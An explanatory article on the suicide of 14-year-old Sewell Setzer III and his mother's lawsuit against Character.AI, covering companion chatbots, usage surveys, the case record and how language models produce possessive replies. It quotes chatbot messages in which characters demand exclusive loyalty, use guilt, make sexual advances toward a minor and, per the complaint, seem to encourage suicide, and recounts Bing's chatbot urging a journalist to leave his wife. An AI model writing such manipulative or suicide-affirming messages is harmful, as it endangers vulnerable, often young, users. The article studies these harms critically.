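# The death of Sewell Setzer III and companion chatbots that manipulate vulnerable users

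## Companion chatbots before the case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. Over the previous ten months, he had engaged in romantic and sexual role-play with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, that October. Her lawsuit became the first widely followed test of whether courts can hold the maker of a companion chatbot responsible for a user's death.

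A companion chatbot is one that a company offers for ongoing personal conversation, such as friendship, romance or role-play, rather than for tasks. Replika, Chai and Nomi are examples. People open an assistant such as ChatGPT to get something done, and a good session may last two minutes. With a companion, the product is the conversation itself, which has no natural end. The chatbot has a name, a personality and often a backstory. The distinction is blurry in practice, because both kinds run on the same sort of program and many people confide in their assistants.

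### How one model plays millions of characters

That program is a language model. Developers train it on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "The queen smiled and", it computes a probability for every possible next piece. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It repeats these steps many times to produce a chatbot's reply, which nobody wrote in advance.

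A character is a set of instructions that steers this process. According to the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2024), a Character.AI user creates one by filling in a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting and a longer "definition", which usually contains sample dialogue. The model receives all this as context for the conversation. If the context describes a queen who speaks tenderly to a young lord, the most likely continuation is more tender speech. Given a different form, the same model continues as a physics teacher or a therapist. One model can therefore play millions of characters without anyone programming each one separately. Users can also write a "persona" for themselves, which gives the model a second role to respond to.

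The character's creator writes only its greeting. The model generates the rest of the character's lines, and creators cannot read the conversations that other people have with their characters. The information a creator enters in the form makes some responses more likely, but patterns from training can outweigh it. According to Garcia's complaint, a user can instruct a character not to behave sexually and get the opposite. A teenager who invents a character for fun therefore has little control over what it later writes to a stranger.

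### The ELIZA effect

People were confiding in computers long before language models. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. It only searched each typed sentence for a keyword, applied a rule attached to that word, swapped "my" for "your" and returned the result as a question or a prompt. If a user mentioned their mother, it might reply with a request to hear more about the family. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

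The ELIZA effect takes its name from such reactions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, define it as users reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. They distinguish it from anthropomorphic design, the deliberate addition of human-like cues such as names, voices, emotional language or the word "I". Users mostly read these qualities into a program without meaning to, whereas anthropomorphic design is a company's decision.

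Scholars disagree about whether modern chatbots merely repeat the old illusion. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models really do differ from ELIZA, because the impression of talking to an agent collapses quickly with ELIZA but survives with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that accuracy can decline over long conversations, and that even perfect consistency would not show that users are right to think they are talking to an agent. Better performance could simply strengthen the ELIZA effect. Both sides agree that the impression is now much harder to shake, which matters more for a vulnerable user than the philosophical question.

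In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations that Character.AI's design made its characters seem human. She alleged that the interface showed an ellipsis like the one messaging apps display while a person types, that the characters used filler such as "Uhm" and "Heh" and stuttered to convey nervousness, and that many of them insisted they were real people when asked. The court assumed these allegations were true for an early ruling and had not yet tested them.

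### What people want from companions, and how many use them

Some users set out to find a partner or a friend in a chatbot, but many do not. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their relationships with chatbots. These relationships tended to develop after people had started using a chatbot for some practical purpose. Members reported less loneliness, support at any hour and better mental health, though some also described emotional dependence. People go to the forum to share good news about their AI partners, and the sample includes only its most popular posts, so the study helps explain the appeal of these relationships but provides very little evidence of how often they go wrong.

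Estimates of use vary widely, mainly because surveys use different questions. The best-known figure for teenagers comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and over half used one at least a few times a month. Common Sense Media is an advocacy group that wants these products banned for minors, and it defined them broadly. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey counted any "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with", including general tools like ChatGPT. A few months later, in *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked teenagers about specific uses of chatbots. They found that 64% used chatbots at all, 16% had used them for casual conversation,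 and 12%, or about one in eight, had used them for emotional support or advice. The last two figures are a better guide to how many teenagers use chatbots for companionship.

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that 36% of nine-year-olds have used one, rising to 73% at 13. Among 9- to 17-year-olds who use AI, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 45% of those who feel lonely sometimes or often had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never feel lonely. A single survey cannot show whether lonely children seek out chatbots or chatbots take the place of friends, and the report allows for both.

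Figures for adults have the same problem. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put "AI companion users" at 27% of adults who use the internet, but it counted anyone who had used a language model for amusement, as two-thirds of the group had. Only a fifth of the group turned to it when lonely, and 9% used it for romantic chat. Those who turned to it when lonely were therefore about 5% of internet-using adults, close to Pew's 4% for companionship, and the romantic users were roughly 2.5%. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of adults had tried a companion app, including those who did so only once. Romantic use looks more common among young adults. Utah Policy's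 *Secret Soulmates* describes a survey of 2,431 adults aged 18 to 30 in which 15% of those with a human partner regularly talked with a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner.

Most of this happens on general assistants. Pew found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The dedicated apps are a small part of the market, but they had large user bases at their peak. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite 20 million Character.AI users in March 2024 and more than 30 million registered Replika users that August.

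### From Google to Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built Character.AI after leaving Google. Shazeer co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in today's language models (Fortune, 2024). De Freitas started the project that became LaMDA, Google's language model for open-ended conversation. By Garcia's account, the two men asked Google in 2021 to let the public use LaMDA, and Google refused, citing its policies on safety and fairness. They left that November and founded Character Technologies.

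The founders opened a test version of the app to the public in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT. Loneliness was part of their pitch from the start. "There are just millions of people who are feeling isolated or lonely," Shazeer told the Washington Post, in an interview for Tiku (2022), *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*. Both founders mentioned a user who had written to say a chatbot had helped with an emotional struggle. Shazeer also liked the idea of presenting language models "in a very raw form", so people could play with the core of the technology.

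Both founders had co-written Google's paper on LaMDA, which warned that people tend to treat human-like programs as social beings even when they know they are talking to a machine. Character.AI's main answer to this risk at launch was a line at the top of every chat: "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" De Freitas compared it to the notice before a film that takes liberties with real events. The disclaimer seems poorly suited to the problem because, according to the paper, knowing that a character is artificial does not stop people from treating it as a social being.

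The company grew fast. It raised $193 million at a valuation of about $1 billion and released a mobile app in May 2023. By January 2024 the site had 3.5 million visitors a day, the great majority of them aged 16 to 30. The app was free, but a $9.99 monthly subscription bought faster replies, priority in the queue and early access to new features, including synthetic voices for the characters from about November 2023. Subscriptions fell far short of covering costs. According to Garcia's complaint, the company had an estimated 139,000 subscribers and running costs of $30 million a month, so each subscriber would have had to pay about $215 a month for it to break even. Google rehired both founders in August 2024 in a $2.7 billion licensing deal, a connection that later helped make Google a defendant.

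Until mid-2024, the app stores rated Character.AI as suitable for ages 12 and up. The rating changed to 17+ around July, according to the complaint, though the court's summary has the old rating lasting until August. Both dates are months after Setzer's death, so at 14 he was within the permitted age range the whole time he used the app. Garcia also alleges that the app had no real barrier to minors, such as asking users to confirm that they were 18.

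### Two warnings in 2023

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, a father of two, who had spent six weeks in intense conversation with a character named Eliza on the app Chai. In messages that his widow showed the newspaper, the chatbot suggested that he loved it more than his wife and wrote of the two of them living together in paradise. His widow believed he would still be alive without those conversations. Her belief does not prove that they caused his death, and he had been growing desperate about climate change for some time before they began. But the chatbot's jealous and possessive tone had been publicly reported a few weeks before Setzer first opened Character.AI.

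In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. Within days, users worldwide found that their companions deflected romantic and sexual conversation. Many described the change as a bereavement or said their partner had turned cold overnight, and moderators of the app's Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February. Users were so attached to their companions that removing a risky feature also did harm. Two years later, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that coping with model updates and loss was one of the six main themes on the forum they studied, so the problem was not limited to Replika.

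### Terms borrowed from human relationships

Critics of companion chatbots describe such messages in terms that researchers developed for how people treat each other, such as coercive control. This is a pattern of behaviour, such as isolation, jealousy and threats, by which one partner dominates another. The sociologist Evan Stark made the term widely known with his 2007 book *Coercive Control*, in which he argued that counting assaults misses most of what happens in an abusive relationship. The harm builds up as victims lose friends and have to account for their movements, until they have little freedom left. England and Wales made such conduct a crime in 2015. A single jealous message is far from enough to show such a pattern, so the transcript of a whole relationship is better evidence than a screenshot. In Elon University's survey, 6% of companion users said that their chatbot at times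 discouraged them from talking with other people.

Grooming is the process by which an adult prepares a child for sexual abuse. The psychologists Georgia Winters and Elizabeth Jeglic divide it into five stages. The abuser selects a victim, gains access to and isolates the child, builds trust, gradually makes sexual talk and touch seem normal, and tries to keep the child silent after the abuse. Families often miss grooming because much of it looks like kindness at the time.

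Emotional manipulation is a broader category, which isn't limited to couples or to the treatment of children. It means influencing someone through guilt, fear of loss or neediness instead of reasons they could weigh. Someone who says "Stay, the film starts at eight" is giving a reason to stay, while someone who says "If you leave, I'll have nobody" is using guilt.

All of these terms were developed to describe people who want something from their victims, so they are hard to apply to software. In his 1996 paper "Manipulative Actions", the philosopher Robert Noggle ties manipulation to the manipulator's intention, but a program that predicts text does not intend to keep anyone from their friends. One response is to judge the messages by their pattern and their effect on the reader. Another is to look for the intention in the company that designed the product and profits from long conversations.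 Garcia takes the second approach in her complaint, which accuses Character Technologies and its founders, rather than any character, of abusing and grooming children through the way they built the app.

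## April 2023 to February 2024: the relationship and the death

Garcia first heard of Character.AI the day after her son died, when a detective told her it was the last app open on his phone. She is a lawyer, and over the next two months she reset his password, recovered some of his conversations and found a journal in his bedroom. Most of what the public knows about his last ten months comes from that search. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) gives the dates and some of the messages. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025), an article in The New York Times Magazine, added previously unpublished conversations. The account in the court's May 2025 ruling only restates Garcia's allegations, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

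The messages, the journal and the school's disciplinary notices are documents, but the complaint's recurring claim that the app caused each change in Setzer is an allegation.

### April to December 2023

Setzer turned 14 on 31 March 2023. According to the complaint, he began using Character.AI on 14 April. Garcia gives that date "on information and belief", meaning that she believes it but cannot yet vouch for it. Barron also says he downloaded the app that month.

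At first he tried many characters, including a teacher and a therapist. When he told the therapist character that nobody loved or liked him, it replied with general words of comfort. By summer he had settled on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen from the television series *Game of Thrones*, whom he called Dany. He wrote to this character almost every day, usually as an invented member of her royal family, and many of the conversations were sexual.

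His family noticed a change but did not know about the app. According to Garcia's complaint, by May or June he was withdrawn, spent more time alone in his room and had low self-esteem. He also quit the school's junior varsity basketball team, which astonished his mother, since he was already 6 feet 3 inches tall and his father had played at a high level in college. On a beach holiday in September, he stayed in the hotel room with his phone while his younger brothers swam.

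Setzer then got into trouble at school. Barron reports that he received his first demerit on 31 August, for falling asleep in class the day after a very long session on Character.AI. He got two more in September and seven in October. The complaint lists six citations for lateness, which Garcia says happened because he couldn't wake up in the morning. Lost sleep is the most concrete harm she alleges, because records for at least one day show both the late session and what happened in class. The evidence linking the other changes to the app is mainly their timing. They began after he started using it, but he had also just turned 14, an age at which many children pull away from their parents.

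Late in 2023 he started paying for the $9.99 monthly subscription with a debit card that his parents loaded with $20 a month for the school's vending machines. They never checked the statements because the sums were so small. He had to share his passcode with them as a condition of having a phone, and they looked through his social media but found nothing alarming. They had never heard of the app and had no reason to open it.

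When Setzer's parents took his phone away, at night or as a punishment, he looked for other ways to reach the chatbots. According to the complaint, he searched the house for old devices. Once he told his mother he needed her computer for schoolwork, which was true, and then used it to create a new email address and a second Character.AI account.

His parents also found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. Barron adds that Setzer had Asperger's, a form of autism, and that his parents had wondered whether it explained his difficulties. The therapist talked to them about dopamine and social media addiction and recommended that he spend less time on social media. Neither his parents nor the therapist knew about Character.AI. Garcia treats the diagnoses as a result of his use of the app, but they show only that he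 was unwell by late 2023, not what made him unwell or whether he turned to the characters partly because he already felt low.

### The last week

On Friday 23 February 2024, Setzer talked back to a teacher and said he was trying to get kicked out of school. The school put him on behavioural probation that month, one step short of expulsion. His parents took his phone and told him he would not get it back until the school year ended in May, a much longer ban than any before.

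That day he wrote in his journal that it hurt to have Dany constantly on his mind and that he would do anything to get back to her. His mother saw none of this, and over the weekend he watched television and seemed to be coping. She learned after his death that he had tried to reach Character.AI through her Kindle and her work computer.

Other journal entries show how real the relationship had become to him. In one, which is undated, he wrote that he could not go a day without the character and that both of them would "get really depressed and go crazy" when they were apart. In another, he listed what he was grateful for, including his life, not being lonely and his experiences with Daenerys.

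The word "shift" recurs in the entries Barron quotes from the final days. Setzer wrote that he stayed in his room because there he began to "detach from 'reality'" and felt closer to Dany. He hoped to "heal soon, and shift soon", and on the Saturday he wrote that he would shift that day to Westeros, the world of *Game of Thrones*. He may have picked up the word online. "Reality shifting", a practice that spread on TikTok from about 2020, involves trying to move one's awareness into a fictional world, usually while lying in bed. It does not involve dying, but Setzer seems to have connected it with death at some point. The published entries do not show when.

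He spent Monday and Tuesday evening at his father's house while the phone stayed at his mother's. His last journal entry repeats "I will shift" 29 times down a page. On Wednesday 28 February he returned to his mother's house, found the phone and opened Character.AI. He promised the Daenerys character that he would come home to it. It replied that it loved him too and asked him to come as soon as possible. He asked what it would say if he could come home right now, and it answered, "please do my sweet king". He took his own life moments later and died in hospital that night.

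Setzer died in February 2024, but some sources give the wrong year. The court's summary gives 2025, a few lines after dating the confiscation of his phone to February 2024. Barron's article, published in October 2025, opens with "Last February", which also suggests 2025. Garcia filed her lawsuit in October 2024, so he could not have died in 2025.

Garcia first saw her son's behaviour that week as a screen addiction, with the confiscated phone causing a kind of withdrawal, and the complaint also describes addiction and dependency. But after reading more of his messages and the journal, she told Barron that he had been "grieving someone in his mind". This account fits the journal entries better, because he wrote about missing Dany and hardly mentioned missing an app. It also helps to explain why a sensible punishment, of a kind his parents had used before, could have distressed him so much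 without anyone noticing.

### The request for loyalty

The best-known possessive message comes from a conversation about staying alive. In the court's summary, Setzer tells the Daenerys character that the world he is in is cruel and that he is meaningless there. He says he will "keep living and trying to get back to you" and asks the character not to hurt itself either. It promises, then asks him to promise one more thing. When he says he will do anything, it asks him to stay loyal and not to "entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women".

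News reports usually quote only the last line, which reads as plain jealousy on its own. In the full exchange, the character has just helped to draw out a promise that he will go on living, and it then asks for a second, that he turn away from any girl who might like him. For a boy of 14 who had never had a girlfriend, the second promise could only make the character more important.

Setzer offered exclusive love before the character asked for it. During the summer, according to Barron, he told the character that he was falling in love and could not imagine life without it, and swore that it would be his "one and only love". The character replied that it felt pure happiness. Months later, in late 2023, it demanded that he shut out other women. In the published messages, this demand is the clearest case of a character adding something that he had not just raised himself.

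### The messages about suicide

Setzer raised the subject of suicide with more than one character, and their replies varied widely. In September 2023 he told a character called "Are-you-feeling-okay" that he was thinking of killing himself. It asked him not to, wrote about the happy times he would miss, and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. He replied, "You really don't understand."

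That winter he told the Daenerys character the same thing. Barron quotes several replies discouraging suicide. The character asked why he would do such a thing, wrote that it would never forgive itself if he ended his life, and said "I would die if I lost you." He answered with a fantasy of them dying together. When it asked why, he wrote that he hated himself and was not good enough for the character. It expressed dismay and asked whether he had a plan. A few minutes later the conversation returned to sexual role-play.

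These replies discourage suicide, which should count in the characters' favour. They also rely almost entirely on guilt and the fear of loss, the usual tools of emotional manipulation. A frightened friend might well say the same things, but a friend could also have phoned his mother and would probably not have changed the subject to sex, as the characters did.

The complaint alleges that after Setzer expressed suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys character brought the subject up "over and over". ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes a question from the lawsuit's screenshots. The character told Setzer that it would not hate him for his answer, then asked, "Have you actually been considering suicide?"

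The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone in the United States can call or text, advises friends to ask directly about suicide, because the question does not put the idea into someone's head. It also advises them to keep the person safe and connect them with help. The character could ask the question as a counsellor would, but it could respond to the answer only with more dialogue.

In the same conversation, the character asked Setzer whether he had a plan. He said he was considering something but did not know if it would work. According to Garcia's complaint, the character answered, "That's not a reason not to go through with it." This reply has shaped the case more than any other. Taken at face value, it means that a suicidal child should not let his doubts stop him.

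The sentence may have been a garbled attempt to say the opposite. Barron describes what may be the same conversation, since the character asks about a plan in both accounts, and in his version it is trying to dissuade Setzer. He leaves out the damaging sentence and the complaint's narrative leaves out the character's dismay, so a fair reading would need both accounts. Even if the character had been arguing against suicide for several messages, one reversed sentence at the moment of doubt would still be dangerous, because a person in that state may be looking for permission and has no reason to assume a mistake.

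### "Come home"

In late 2023, Setzer himself raised the idea of coming home. Barron quotes him apologising to the Daenerys character for taking so long and promising that everything would be okay once they were together. The character asked him to promise not to leave again, saying "I can't do this alone anymore." He wrote that he could not bear the loneliness either. It urged him to get there as quickly as possible and then to "come home". The conversation soon turned romantic.

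Within the story, these lines are ordinary. A screenwriter would have written much the same replies for a queen who wants a man of her own house to return after too long away. The story was still running on the last night, when the character called Setzer Daenero, the name of one of his personas. In the loyalty exchange, too, he was going to get back to Dany by staying alive.

By February 2024 the phrase probably meant something else to him. His journal describes Dany waiting for him until he found the courage to "detach from this reality". CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death* reports that Garcia believes he thought he could enter "her world" by ending his life in this one. That is his mother's inference, but the journal supports it. The complaint says he lacked the maturity to understand that Dany was not real. The journal suggests a slightly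 different view, that he thought she belonged to another world, which he might be able to reach.

Barron found that the character's replies depended heavily on Setzer's wording. The character tried to stop him when he wrote "suicide" or "kill", but told him to hurry when he wrote that he was trying to get to it or would see it soon. A person who had been in both kinds of conversation would have connected them.

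Engineers had met this problem before Character.AI existed. Former Google employees told Barron about their work on Meena, the chatbot that Shazeer and De Freitas built at Google before LaMDA. The team found it easy to get a proper response when a user spoke openly of suicide, but hard when the user spoke in hints or metaphors, as suicidal people often do. One former employee said that suicide had been "a big, big, big discussion". The project's head of safety, Romal Thoppilan, wrote a memo on how the model should handle such situations, and later followed the two founders to Character.AI. The people who built the app therefore had good reason to know that a chatbot could miss a euphemism, though this does not show that they foresaw this one or had a reliable way to catch it.

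### How far this resembles coercive control

The published messages are a small sample from ten months of conversation, so they can show which tactics of coercive control appear but not how often.

The demand for exclusivity and the declarations of need, such as the line about not being able to go on alone, are both easy to find in the messages. Setzer's journal suggests that he took this need seriously, because he believed the character became depressed whenever he was away. An abusive partner who says "I can't cope without you" makes the other person feel responsible for their survival, and the character's messages seem to have had a similar effect on Setzer. The journal entry is undated, so it cannot be tied to any particular message.

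It is harder to judge whether the chatbot isolated Setzer. He withdrew from his family, his team and his lessons, but in the published messages the chatbot asks him to turn away other women, not to avoid his parents or friends. He may have withdrawn simply because the conversations took up his time and he preferred them.

Much of what Evan Stark described in abusive relationships is missing here. The character did not ask where Setzer had been, check his phone, make rules about his clothes, meals or movements, or punish him for disobedience. It did not control his money. He paid for the subscription, but the company set the price, and no published message shows a character asking him to spend anything. "I would die if I lost you" would be a classic threat if a partner said it to stop someone from leaving, but the character said it in reply to a boy who had just said he thought about killing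 himself. During the five days when his parents had his phone, the character did nothing, because it produced text only in reply to his. The closest thing to pursuit was the company emailing him about the app several times, according to Garcia's complaint.

Setzer also raised the subject first in most of these exchanges. He was the first to mention exclusive love, coming home and suicide, and he started the last conversation. The characters took up each theme and usually made it more intense. There are exceptions besides the loyalty demand. In an early chat that Barron reports, the character playing a teacher turned a scene about bad behaviour sexual, and the complaint alleges that characters made sexual advances even though Setzer had mentioned his age.

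An adult who sent a child these messages could not excuse them by saying the child had started it. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that an adult who had sent them to her son would be in prison. Who started it matters more in judging whether this was coercive control, because that term describes one partner imposing their will on another. The record looks more like a loop in which a lonely boy supplied the themes and a program returned them in stronger form. He ended up with some of the beliefs a controlled partner has, chiefly that someone else could not manage without him, but the messages the public has seen fall well short of the pattern that Stark's term describes.

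### Who wrote the explicit replies

Character.AI let users rewrite a character's replies. When Garcia sued, Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, told CBS News that an internal investigation had found "a number of instances" in which her son rewrote a character's responses to make them explicit. Ruoti said the most sexually graphic responses "were not originated by the Character".

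The complaint had already addressed this possibility. It explains that the word "edited" appears beneath a reply that a user has changed, and acknowledges that the word appears under some replies in a conversation Garcia had recovered. Michigan Public (2024), reporting on a later lawsuit by other families, describes the same label. Garcia responds that the label does not show the original text, so she cannot tell whether it was more or less harmful, and that the company has the originals or should have them. She also states that, to the best of her knowledge, nobody altered the screenshots in the complaint except where the label is visible.

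Ruoti's statement is probably true, since the complaint itself confirms that some edits exist, but he gave no number and published no originals. He spoke only of the most graphic replies, which leaves open who wrote the milder sexual ones. He said nothing to CBS News about edits to the request for loyalty, the messages about suicide or the final exchange, which matter more to the question of manipulation than the explicit scenes do.

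Editing also makes it harder to separate Setzer's writing from the model's. The model predicts each reply from the conversation so far, so a reply that Setzer had rewritten would normally influence the ones after it. By making one message more explicit, he could have made later, unedited messages more explicit too. The company can fairly say that Setzer steered the conversation, though Garcia can fairly answer that he was 14 and the company's model followed wherever he led.

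In a September 2025 court filing, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony, the family's lawyers state that Setzer "created characters" that produced sexually explicit exchanges and messages encouraging suicide. He may therefore have shaped some of the characters from the beginning, as well as correcting their replies. The lawyers do not say whether he created the Daenerys character, but the model generated its replies either way.

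### What the public cannot see

No complete record of Setzer's conversations is public. Garcia attached the transcript of one conversation with the Daenerys character to her complaint, along with screenshots from others, and Barron quoted from several more. Lawyers and journalists selected these striking passages, and only the full log would show how much of the ten months was jealousy, sex or idle chat. The company presumably has that log, and the family's lawyers have obtained at least part of it, since their filing cites spreadsheets of messages.

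The largest known gap is in the last few minutes. Setzer wrote more that evening than the four lines quoted in the court's summary. Garcia told CBS News in 2024 that he had also said he was scared, missed the character and wanted its affection. In September 2025 she told the Senate subcommittee that she had since learned of further statements from the minutes before his death. Her lawyers had read them, but she had not been allowed to. Character Technologies claimed that they were its confidential "trade secrets", and she objected that no parent should have to hear that a child's final thoughts "belong to a corporation".

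The lawyers' filing confirms part of her account. On page 19 they describe a message that Setzer sent to the character "just minutes before he took his own life", and call it the most significant evidence so far. The public copy blacks out both the message and what Shazeer said about it when the lawyers questioned him under oath, which confirms that the words are secret. The page gives no reason for the redaction, so Garcia's testimony is the only evidence that the company called them a trade secret.

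Her lawyers argue that the message is powerful evidence of a causal link between the app and the death. They were writing to keep Shazeer in the lawsuit, and readers who cannot see the message cannot check their description of it. Its wording could greatly change how one reads the final exchange. If Setzer plainly told the character that he was about to kill himself, then "please do" was a reply to that statement, and it is very hard to read "come home" innocently. If he wrote only of going to the character, her last line is what it appears to be in the published version, a continuation of a love story, although Setzer no longer read it as fiction.

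## How a language model comes to write possessive and manipulative messages

Setzer's last message is redacted, but the software answered it the same way it had answered all his others over ten months. It put together a text for the model to continue. The model can write a possessive reply because the conversation so far makes one likely, or because the company's training has made such replies more likely in every conversation. Readers can learn a good deal about the conversation's effect from transcripts. The effect of training is harder to study, and most of the public evidence about it comes from other companies.

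### What goes into a reply

Each time a user sends a message, the app builds a new prompt, the full text that the model will continue. Character.AI's engineers wrote in a post, available in Chinese translation as *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计* ("Prompt Design at Character.AI"), that their prompt can include the character's details, the user's persona and other attributes, any memories the user has pinned, and the conversation so far. Chai works in much the same way. *Prompt Guiding Explained*, Chaiverse's guide for outside developers, describes each character on the app as just a name, a persona and an example conversation.

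The model then produces the reply piece by piece. Suppose the character is a queen, and the user, playing a young lord, says he is taking a girl from school to a dance. After producing "The queen's eyes", the model might, to use invented numbers, give "narrow" a probability of 0.4 and "soften" 0.2, and spread the rest over thousands of other words. The software draws one at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "narrow", a jealous speech becomes likely, because writers rarely follow that word with a kind reply. If it draws "soften", the queen will probably tell him to enjoy himself. Real replies depend on chance in the same way, so a user could get either speech by sending the same message twice. A single screenshot therefore shows that a model can write a certain message, but gives little idea of how often it does.

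The model stores nothing about the user between replies. When a character seems to remember a promise, the app has put that promise, or some trace of it, into the prompt.

### Why jealousy is a likely continuation

Language models learn from web archives and books that contain a great deal of romance and fan fiction. In those stories, lovers beg each other to stay, rivals appear and couples promise to be faithful. A considerate goodbye such as "Have fun, see you on Sunday" adds little drama, so such goodbyes are probably rarer in fiction than in life. A model that continues love stories tends to reproduce that imbalance. Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, call such recurring patterns "masterplots", story templates that give a role to the user as well as to the chatbot.

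One of their examples involved a search engine's chatbot rather than a companion app. In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology journalist at The New York Times, spent two hours talking with the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. It began by describing itself as software. Its replies became emotional when Roose asked how it felt about its rules. After he suggested that its makers feared it would betray them, it listed ways it could harm people. Then it asked whether he trusted and liked it. He wrote that he did, and it declared its love and told him to leave his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, its reply was businesslike again.

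Roine and colleagues worked from the transcript, so their account of which remark prompted which plot is an interpretation. But a program that continues whatever kind of text it has received would explain the abrupt changes of tone much better than a lasting attachment would.

Companies can make a model's writing more like fiction by training it further on fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai did this with GPT-J, a freely available language model, using novels and other literature, after finding that ordinary conversational data led to "bland and uninteresting responses". Chai wanted drama, and jealousy is a common source of it.

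### How each reply steers the next

Each reply becomes part of the prompt for later replies. If a user answers a jealous line, the model continues a story in which the character is jealous, so more jealousy becomes likely. Many apps also let users regenerate a reply, replacing it with a new one. If a user regenerates replies until the character sounds devoted, the conversation shows only a devoted character, and the model continues that pattern. Users can steer the story even more directly by editing replies, as Setzer did with some of the chatbot's. All of these actions change the text that the model continues, but not the model itself.

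As a conversation grows, the character's description makes up less of the prompt. On Character.AI, the description has room for roughly 90 words (the optional definition is longer), while an evening of role-play can run to thousands. Characters may then gradually depart from their descriptions, which researchers call persona drift. In a 2024 paper, "Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs", Kenneth Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots with assigned personas talk to each other and found significant drift within eight rounds.

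Garcia's side tested how well Character.AI's characters followed their instructions and reported the results in the complaint she filed in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. In June 2024, a tester registered as a 13-year-old created a character named after Beth Dutton, from the television series *Yellowstone*. Its instructions included the line that Beth "would never kiss or be sexual with anyone", but the character kissed the tester within a few exchanges. Another character, whose definition ruled out telling stories, told one as soon as the tester asked. A third, which was never supposed to curse, supplied a list of curse words. In a new chat, the same character was more reluctant but still supplied some, which shows how much a character's responses can vary from one sample to the next.

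Garcia argues that these failures prove the company, not the character's creator, controls what a character writes. The tests covered only a handful of conversations over about two hours, so they can't show how often instructions fail. But failures were not unusual for models of that period. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over successive versions, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. An unwanted kiss is therefore weak evidence that anyone designed the app to produce it. However, Meta's figures support Garcia's broader point that companies can make characters follow their instructions far more reliably.

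In August 2024, a tester who had again registered as 13 opened a character called "CEO", which the app had recommended. The tester wrote 80 words in the conversation and the model wrote 4,135. The scene became sexual, and the character said that the user belonged to it alone and that it would never let them go. Setzer had introduced most of the themes in his conversations, but here the possessiveness appeared with almost no prompting from the user. The character's creator may have written this into the character's definition, so the test doesn't show whether the possessiveness came from the model's own tendencies or the creator's instructions.

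### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user even when that means being untruthful or acting against the user's interests. In her complaint, Garcia blames it for the story that the character should have refused to tell, arguing that developers train models to be helpful and polite. Roine and colleagues compare it to the "yes, and" rule of improvised theatre, in which actors accept whatever a partner offers and build on it. Good improvisers also create tension, but Roine and colleagues argue that chatbots follow a rule closer to "yes, and yes", validating the user at every step.

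In a love story, jealousy can be a form of sycophancy, even though a jealous partner complains and makes demands. A user who has written that the character is his one and only love can take her demand for loyalty as a compliment, because it seems to prove that she feels the same. The demand pleases him but also restricts him. A test that only checks whether a chatbot flatters people or agrees with their opinions could easily miss this kind of demand.

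### Design features that make the words believable

The message "I'll be lonely without you" pressures a reader only if the reader feels that someone is there to be lonely. Freire and colleagues call the tendency to perceive a mind behind fluent text "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

Anthropomorphic design adds to that impression. Character.AI advertised "AIs that feel alive", and after Setzer's death it introduced two-way voice calls with characters. According to the complaint, the company recommended voices to match each character, such as a young woman's voice for a young female character. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) reviews earlier experiments on such features. In one, a name, a face and a sociable style increased users' trust in a chatbot. In another, some people took a chatbot for a human even though the researchers had labelled it as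 a chatbot.

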